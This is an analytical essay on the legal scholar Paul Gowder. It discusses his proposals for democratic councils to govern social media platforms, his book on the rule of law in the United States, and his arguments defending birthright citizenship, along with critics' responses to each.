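The Board received almost ten thousand public comments. It upheld the suspension but told Facebook to stop making it indefinite and to reassess the danger after a fixed period. Gowder argued that Schmitt had ignored what can happen after an emergency. A court, or something like one, can work out which principles justified the emergency act, so officials who face a similar threat later can follow a rule instead of breaking one. A fixed date also protects the company. Trump's allies can demand an end to an indefinite penalty at any moment, but Facebook can tell them to wait if its rules set a date.

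In January 2023, while the book was in production, Meta announced that it would restore Trump's account, gave its reasons and set out penalties for repeat offences. Gowder added a footnote saying that this fitted his theory. The announcement does fit the theory, but it is weak evidence that the Board constrained Meta. Meta may have wanted Trump back anyway, and a company can easily give reasons for a decision it prefers.

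Gowder did not think the Board was enough. It can hear only a handful of cases, and if it took many more, it would have to rely on staff or split into panels, which could weaken its independence or its consistency. It must include a member from the region that a case concerns, but one of its regions is all of sub-Saharan Africa. Gowder was also unsure that Meta would suffer much for disobeying it. A journalist had alleged that Meta lied to the Board about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Above all, he thought that people who review platform decisions should be more like jurors than judges, because they need to know local conditions.

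### Councils chosen by lot

Facebook had already begun letting users vote on its rules in 2009, but a result would bind the company only if 30% of them took part. Fewer than 1% voted that year. In 2012 Facebook asked users whether to abolish these votes. A huge majority of voters were opposed, but turnout again fell short of 30%, and Facebook abolished the votes.

Gowder (2023) called this a ridiculous waste of time in *Platform Democracy Now!*. He argued that a single vote among hundreds of millions is worth too little to justify an hour of reading policy documents, and that a yes-or-no answer from people in very different countries doesn't mean much. He preferred small, paid groups chosen by lot and given real power. The free-speech organisation Article 19 had proposed "social media councils", and Aviv Ovadya, in a 2021 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, had proposed that citizens' assemblies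 make some of the platforms' hardest decisions. Gowder's plan combines these ideas in a permanent, industry-wide system, beginning with the largest social media companies.

Local councils would form the bottom level, perhaps one for each country, with others for groups such as indigenous nations and religious minorities. Each would have up to about fifty members, drawn at random from users and non-users. About 80% would come from the group the council represents and the rest from the wider population. Members would serve for six months, renewable once, and could remain anonymous. Each council would choose its own procedures, hear appeals from users whose posts a platform had removed, pass on warnings from local people, and propose rule changes for its own area. The company would have to answer each proposal publicly and give reasons, as American government agencies do when they make regulations.

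The local councils would send members to regional councils, where they would hold a majority alongside representatives of workers, charities and governments that respect human rights. Companies would have to show these councils any major rule change in advance, except in an emergency, and about 80% of the regional councils together could block it.

A single global council, chosen by the regional ones, would hear final appeals or pass them to bodies like the Oversight Board. It would have access to confidential company data and publish reports on the harm platforms do. It could propose changes to a product's design, such as limits on resharing posts. It could also admit new local councils and propose reforms to the whole system, which the local councils would have to approve.

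Companies would keep most of their power under this plan. The councils could block a new rule if enough of them agreed, but not impose one. Gowder expected much of the councils' influence to come from public pressure, since a company that ignored a representative council would look bad and might provoke legislation.

Gowder gives the example of the Thai government asking a platform to remove a post under its law against insulting the monarchy. A council with a Thai majority, which the government had no part in choosing, would decide whether to comply, and higher councils would usually defer to it. Gowder compares a refusal to an American jury acquitting someone because it thinks the law is unjust. But the council members would be ordinary people in Thailand, judging a law that could be used against them. Gowder admits that anonymity can't fully protect them. Some would surely vote with the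 government out of fear, and outsiders could mistake the council's decision for Thai public opinion.

He also sketched a scheme for Reddit, which consists of many communities moderated by volunteers. A committee of moderators from other large communities could slow down posting in a harmful community, even if that community had broken no existing rule. This is in tension with his first book, which held that officials should use force only under existing rules. Gowder acknowledged this but replied that Reddit and its moderators already have arbitrary power, and that making moderators act together would probably add more restraint than it removed.

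### What governments would do

Governments would have to start the system, preferably by treaty, because a single country has limited leverage. When Australia tried to make Facebook pay for news, Facebook stopped carrying news there until it won concessions. Governments would also collect the money to pay for the councils, and would exempt the companies from antitrust law so that the companies could share the councils.

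Gowder wanted further laws whether or not anyone built the councils. One would deny lobbyists any say over what a platform removes or recommends, because they have too much reason to please politicians. Another would require large multinational companies to have elected workers' councils, in which subcontracted moderators could vote. He also wanted international human rights law to apply directly to platforms, so that an international body could order one to suspend its service in a country during a crisis like Myanmar's.

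He dismissed the cost as "a drop in the bucket" for an industry that spends billions of dollars a year on moderation, and spoke of a few thousand extra people. His own figures suggest nearly 10,000, at fifty members for each of about 195 countries, before adding minority councils, regional councils or staff. The system would still be affordable, since Facebook alone reportedly had some 40,000 people working on moderation.

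### Objections

Gowda's review was sympathetic, but she thought Gowder underestimated how much of the public wants harmful content. In polls, about a third of Americans believed false claims about the coronavirus vaccine, and a similar share thought Joe Biden had won the 2020 election only through fraud. Gowder had anticipated some of this, writing that including ordinary Indians means including Hindu nationalists and that it would be patronising to imagine oppressed people as innocents. He replied that top-down government has a far worse record, and that councils with outside members and higher levels of appeal can check one another.

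That is a fair reply to the American figures, because a third of the public would get only about a third of the seats. It works less well for the genocide the book begins with. A council drawn at random from Myanmar in 2017 would have had few Rohingya members, and the other members might have shared the army's view of the Rohingya. A separate Rohingya council could have raised the alarm, but somebody would have had to create it in time. Even so, a few Rohingya in direct contact with Facebook's headquarters would have been better than what existed.

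In *Can Democracy Survive Online?* (2024), an essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Gorwa discussed Gowder's book alongside one by the media scholar Nathan Schneider. He thought Gowder put the capacity to govern ahead of legitimacy, and that the result felt much like the status quo, with policy staff in Menlo Park still making the decisions but a large and diverse set of users paid to advise them.

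This undersells the plan, since the councils could overturn moderation decisions and block new rules, which advisers can't do. But Gorwa was right that the companies would stay in charge. In a podcast interview with Justin Hendrix (2023), *Paul Gowder on The Networked Leviathan*, Gowder spoke of "worldwide direct democratic institutions to exercise public authority" over the big platforms, which overstates the councils' power. He admitted in the book that he would like full democratic control of platforms, and he left out stronger powers partly because companies would resist them.

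Gowder relied mainly on pay to get people to take part, and he would raise it until rich and poor people refused at similar rates. He noted that classical Athens paid its citizens to take part, and that Americans in one experiment on content-moderation juries were much more willing to serve if paid. Pay would probably attract enough members, but it is less clear that they would do the work well, particularly in six-month terms with optional training. Gowder also worried that the procedures might become so complicated that only confident, educated people could use them.

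He had more trouble explaining why companies would give up power. He pointed out that European governments had handed powers to the European Union and to their own regions, sometimes to limit their own future choices or to shift the blame for unpopular decisions. Meta had set up its Board, and TikTok had regional safety councils. But if companies are as bad at resisting short-term temptation as he says, they are unlikely to bind themselves for long-term gains. He conceded that participation might have to be compulsory. The plan would then depend on governments, although he designed it partly to keep them from controlling platforms. He suspected that American politics was too dysfunctional for the task and that the European Union might be "the last credible regulator standing".

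Gowder saw that only a body that already represents people fairly can decide fairly whom to include, a problem he called "a mess", and he did not claim that any one body could speak for all the world's users. He proposed starting with an imperfect list and letting excluded groups demand their own councils. This is sensible, but states, companies, charities and human rights officials would draw up the first list, and the global council that hears later demands would grow out of that list, so the groups that most need a council might wait longest for one.

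### Since the book

The Oversight Board has done roughly as well as Gowder expected. In *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, Evelyn Douek found that during its first members' three-year terms, the Board brought about meaningful reforms and exposed decisions that Meta had kept hidden. She also stressed that the Board has power over Meta only as long as Meta permits it.

Few companies have followed Meta's example. *Platform://Democracy* (2023), a report from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, found that most had avoided setting up any such council. Schneider (2024) suggested a smaller step than Gowder's, either letting users elect the Oversight Board's members or choosing ordinary users by lottery and having Meta pay them. A law review article by Monteiro (August 2026) was still discussing the platforms' "missing structural constitution".

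Similar proposals have since appeared for AI companies. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of these companies may be better placed than elected leaders to organise a worldwide public deliberation, though it concedes that a document based on that deliberation would have limited legitimacy.

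## Northwestern since 2020 and the history of law in the United States

Gowder became a professor at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law in 2020. He has also been its associate dean of research and intellectual life, and he now holds the Frederic P. Vose chair, but the dates of both posts are unclear. The podcast directory Podchaser lists him as associate dean in its entry for an interview about his second book, published in 2021, and Northwestern Law now lists the deanship among his past posts. He may have taken the chair between August 2025, when a podcast biography gave his title only as professor of law, and February 2026, when a symposium programme used the new title.

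Gowder has taught constitutional law, torts, professional responsibility and critical race theory, which studies how law creates and protects racial hierarchy. He has also taught law students introductory programming and statistics. A profile titled *Paul A. Gowder Jr* lists him as an elected member of the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the Restatements, summaries of American law that courts often follow. EPLO lists him as a member of its Global Rule of Law Commission.

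### The American record

When he joined Northwestern, Gowder told an interviewer that in his next book he would examine how well the United States lives up to its own ideal of government under law. "Preview: not very well," he added. Hart, an imprint of Bloomsbury, published it as *The Rule of Law in the United States* (Gowder 2021) and made it free to read online.

Gowder argues that the United States has always fallen short of the rule of law, though Americans present their country as the world's model of it. The founders borrowed their ideas from Montesquieu while enslaving people who had no rights and could not testify in court. The government broke one treaty with a Native American nation within two weeks of negotiating it. For decades Southern officials let mobs lynch Black Americans, and since the start of the War on Terror the government has held terrorism suspects without trial.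 In 2019 President Trump asked on Twitter whether a congressman who had annoyed him should be arrested for treason.

Gowder was more interested in what the government did than in the country's founding documents, though these contain a good deal about the rule of law. James Madison, for example, called the concentration of all power in one branch of government the "very definition of tyranny". Gowder thinks the best evidence comes from cases where people whom the law excluded demanded its protection, because officials then had to decide how far that protection went.

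He takes the treatment of Black Americans as the main test because slavery was the earliest and most drastic failure of American law, and because both sides argued about it in legal terms, with abolitionists calling slavery lawless and slaveholders saying that the law had to protect their property. Gowder also credits Black Americans with building much of what the country now has. Their struggle for legal membership produced the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, which promises due process and equal protection, and later the rules of criminal procedure that limit arbitrary policing. The book follows this work from the campaign against lynching to the Black Panthers and the Movement for Black Lives, and treats Martin Luther King Jr. as a theorist of the rule of law.

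This method can show what each side in a fight over the law meant by it, but not which side was right. Slaveholders had their own idea of the rule of law, and the Supreme Court often agreed with them. Gowder says that the abolitionists were right, and the principle of generality from his first book would explain why, but he also says that the new book does not assume his earlier theory. He makes another argument, that denying legal protection to one group corrupts the law for other people too. His examples include the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 and modern immigration law.

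### Slave catchers and immigration officers

In 1837 a slave catcher named Edward Prigg seized a woman named Margaret Morgan in Pennsylvania and took her to Maryland. A Pennsylvania jury convicted him of kidnapping, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1842. Justice Joseph Story declared that Prigg had a right to recapture her without going to court, according to *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (Oxford University Press).

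The 1850 Act did provide for hearings, but federal commissioners ran them without a jury and without letting the accused person testify. A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending someone into slavery and five for letting them go. Gowder calls these hearings "kangaroo courts" and compares them to the vice-admiralty courts, which Britain had used to try American colonists without juries. Slaveholders had reason to prefer hearings without a jury, since a jury had convicted Prigg.

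Officials could not reliably tell an escaped slave from a free person in hearings this poor, and slave catchers used the hearings to kidnap free Black Northerners. Gowder concludes that legal inequality and unfair procedure go together. Officials who think a group has no rights see little need for careful hearings, but they need such hearings to tell who belongs to the group.

Nearly four in ten of the people caught up in the Act's process ended up free, so the hearings were not quite as hopeless as "kangaroo courts" suggests. These people owed their freedom mainly to their own efforts and to activists, most of them Black, which fits Gowder's claim about who made American law work.

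He sees the same pattern in immigration law. Under the "plenary power" doctrine, courts let Congress and the president decide almost freely which foreigners may enter or stay. The doctrine dates from the period when the United States excluded Chinese immigrants on openly racist grounds, and in 2018 it helped Trump to enforce his ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Under expedited removal, an immigration officer can deport someone without a hearing before a judge. Gowder points out that officers have deported American citizens this way, who had a right to stay but no hearing at which to prove it.

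In both examples, though, the damage fell mostly on people who looked to officials like members of the excluded group. Few white Northerners in 1850 feared that a slave catcher would seize them, and most Americans today don't expect to be deported, so a selfish majority could accept that damage. Gowder's better example for persuading such people is from 2020, when the Trump administration sent Border Patrol units to Portland, Oregon, where federal officers beat protesters. Officers used to wide powers over foreigners were using force on citizens in an American city.

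### Property

The book's other main theme is property, which Gowder thinks has both helped and harmed the American rule of law. Secure property protects people from arbitrary power. After the Civil War, freed people wanted land because it would make them independent, but the plan to give them forty acres each failed. Slavery, however, also rested on property rights, and in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) the Supreme Court put the slaveholder's property above the enslaved person's freedom.

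About a century later, the Court began to treat some economic interests of the poor, such as welfare payments, as property that officials could not take away without a fair procedure. Gowder notes that some scholars who complain most about unfair hearings over patents have called this idea "quite laughable and wrong". One is Steven Calabresi, a Northwestern colleague whom Gowder thanks for comments on the manuscript.

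Gowder argues that a legal system which mainly protects what rich people own will always be unstable, because the rich will try to capture it and the poor will have little reason to defend it. He thinks this left the United States open to a demagogue like Trump. The argument is plausible, but American law has favoured property owners for more than two centuries and has survived most of its crises. If a system can be "permanently vulnerable" and still last that long, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the argument.

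### Why keep faith with the law?

The book seems to have had few scholarly reviews, although Fordham Law School held a panel on it in March 2022, which Rizvic (2022) reported in *Book Panel Discusses Question of "Rule of Law" and Race*. Gowder himself discusses one serious objection from critical legal studies, a left-wing movement of the late twentieth century whose members argued that law can't be independent of social and economic power. Most of them rejected the rule of law as an ideal. They might ask why Black Americans should want more of American law if it served slaveholders and then segregationists.

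Gowder's reply draws on the legal scholar Patricia Williams, who argued that only people with other sources of power can safely give up legal rights. The scholars who dismissed those rights had mostly never had to depend on them. Some Black activists have been cynical about American law too, but Gowder thinks that even "cynical legalism" involves recognising that law can be useful to people who have little else. He also recalls his first job out of law school, as a legal aid lawyer in a rural part of Oregon sharply divided by race and class, to show how inequality distorts law even at the local level.

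This is a good reason to keep legal rights, but not yet a reason to think that the Constitution has any claim on people it was written to exclude. Gowder had addressed that problem in *Reconstituting We the People* (Gowder 2019), an article that brings together Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who escaped from slavery, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

The Constitution opens with "We the People", but white men, many of them slaveowners, wrote and ratified it. Gowder asks how Americans today can regard themselves as its authors. He argues that most constitutional theorists assume a "mechanical conception" of democracy. On this view, people rule themselves only if they can control what the government does, for example by voting, and if earlier uses of that power produced its existing institutions. That is why theorists worry so much about judges who strike down laws that elected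 legislators passed.

Gowder thinks the mechanical view defeats itself. People can't vote until some rule settles who can vote and how to count the votes, and they can't have voted on that first rule. So law must come before a democratic people. Habermas and others offer a solution in which a constitution creates a people that lasts across generations. The people's present members can keep making the constitution their own, even though those who first wrote it are dead.

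This works only if the people includes everyone who ought to belong to it. Because of slavery, Jim Crow and mass incarceration, Gowder concludes that the American "We the People" has never properly existed. Douglass came to believe that the Constitution, read properly, was an antislavery document. Gowder takes from him and later Black thinkers the idea that excluded people can demand what the Constitution promises, even if the men who wrote it never meant to keep those promises. If they succeed, they can make the Constitution legitimate retroactively. Until then, they have some reason to act as if it were justified while knowing that it isn't, an attitude Gowder calls "cynical faith".

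The article explains well how someone can appeal to the Constitution without excusing it. The retroactive part is harder to accept, because people who died in slavery never became part of the "we", and nothing later generations win can include them. It is also not obvious why excluded people should repair this constitution if they could write a better one.

### Citizenship and the courts

In August 2025 Gowder discussed the state of the rule of law in the United States on a podcast, Circumscription's *Equals Under The Law*. The episode's notes link to Margaret Morgan's case and to a May 2025 interview in which Trump, asked whether he had to uphold the Constitution, answered "I don't know." The notes also include a recommendation for a book by the economist Timur Kuran on why people hide their political opinions, a subject relevant to Gowder's theory that people will stand up to officials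 only if they expect others to do the same.

His 2026 article in the *Boston University Law Review*, "Reflections of an Unqualified Affirmative Action Hire", grew out of a lawsuit against Northwestern. A group opposed to racial preferences sued the university in July 2024, alleging, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the law school discriminated against white, heterosexual, cisgender men in hiring. That November, in slides for a talk with almost the same title, Gowder (2024) asked how the country had got from *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, to a lawsuit over "hiring too many Black folks". He does not seem to have said anything substantial about AI in 2025 or 2026.

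Most of his recent work defends birthright citizenship. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of children born to undocumented parents or to parents on temporary visas. The legal scholars Randy Barnett and Ilan Wurman then suggested that Trump might have a case, because "jurisdiction" could mean something like allegiance.

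Kreis, Bernick and Gowder (2025) replied in *Birthright Citizenship and the Dunning School of Unoriginal Meanings* that this reading contradicts the text, the history, the precedents and an unbroken tradition. They also argued that weakening the rule would make everyone's citizenship less secure and give officials arbitrary power over vulnerable people, an argument much like the one in Gowder's book about immigration law. The title refers to a group of historians who portrayed Reconstruction as a mistake.

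Some critics on the left thought such replies did harm. Drall and Moyn (2026), in *Birthright Citizenship and the Politics of Constitutional Law (Part I)*, complained that liberals had ridiculed Trump's reading and then helped to normalise it "by consenting to struggle on the terrain of their enemies". They wanted liberals to defend birthright citizenship as a matter of politics and principle.

Gowder (2026) answered them in *Politics and Legal Arguments Can Coexist*. He agreed that judges' politics affect their decisions, but held that some legal arguments are still better than others and some are too bad to make honestly. For example, he thinks it outrageous that small states have as many senators as large ones, but sees no good-faith way to call this unconstitutional. (This also limits what he can hope for from Douglass's approach, since the Constitution's promises can't be used against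 its plainest terms.) By the same standard, scholars can show that the attack on birthright citizenship is mere politics only by showing how bad its legal arguments are.

He also argued that because the arguments were already public, ignoring them would only let the Supreme Court adopt them unopposed. A good reply might embarrass Chief Justice John Roberts or Justice Amy Coney Barrett out of accepting them. If it failed, it would at least force the majority to write something visibly foolish or wicked, which later lawyers could use to get the decision reversed. Gowder agreed that political action was also necessary, but doubted that law professors were better at it than other people. He wrote that answering bad legal arguments was "just doing our damn jobs".

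Later that year the Court ruled against Trump's order. Roberts wrote the majority opinion, according to the Civitas Institute. Gowder had hoped for this result, though nobody can tell whether the scholars' replies affected it. Drall and Moyn can also claim some support. Dorf (2026) notes in *Is Legal Realism an Impediment to Judicial Resistance to Authoritarianism?* that three justices voted to uphold the order and a fourth thought it broke a statute but not the Constitution. Four of the nine therefore accepted a position that Gowder had called frivolous. He would probably answer that conservative justices listen to Barnett, not to him or Moyn, so silence from the left would have changed nothing. Trump has since issued a new order on birthright citizenship.

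Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Faculty Publications* lists two more forthcoming articles by Gowder on the subject, including "The Worst Anti-Citizenship Arguments". In *Never Send to Know on Whom the Boot Stomps* (2026), an essay that began as a lecture at an Alabama symposium, he goes beyond defending the existing rule. He argues that Black Americans' experience of tyranny can help people resist it now, and that disputed claims to belong are part of what makes the American people. On this view, citizenship for everyone born in the country is "a floor, not a ceiling", and others may have a claim to it too.
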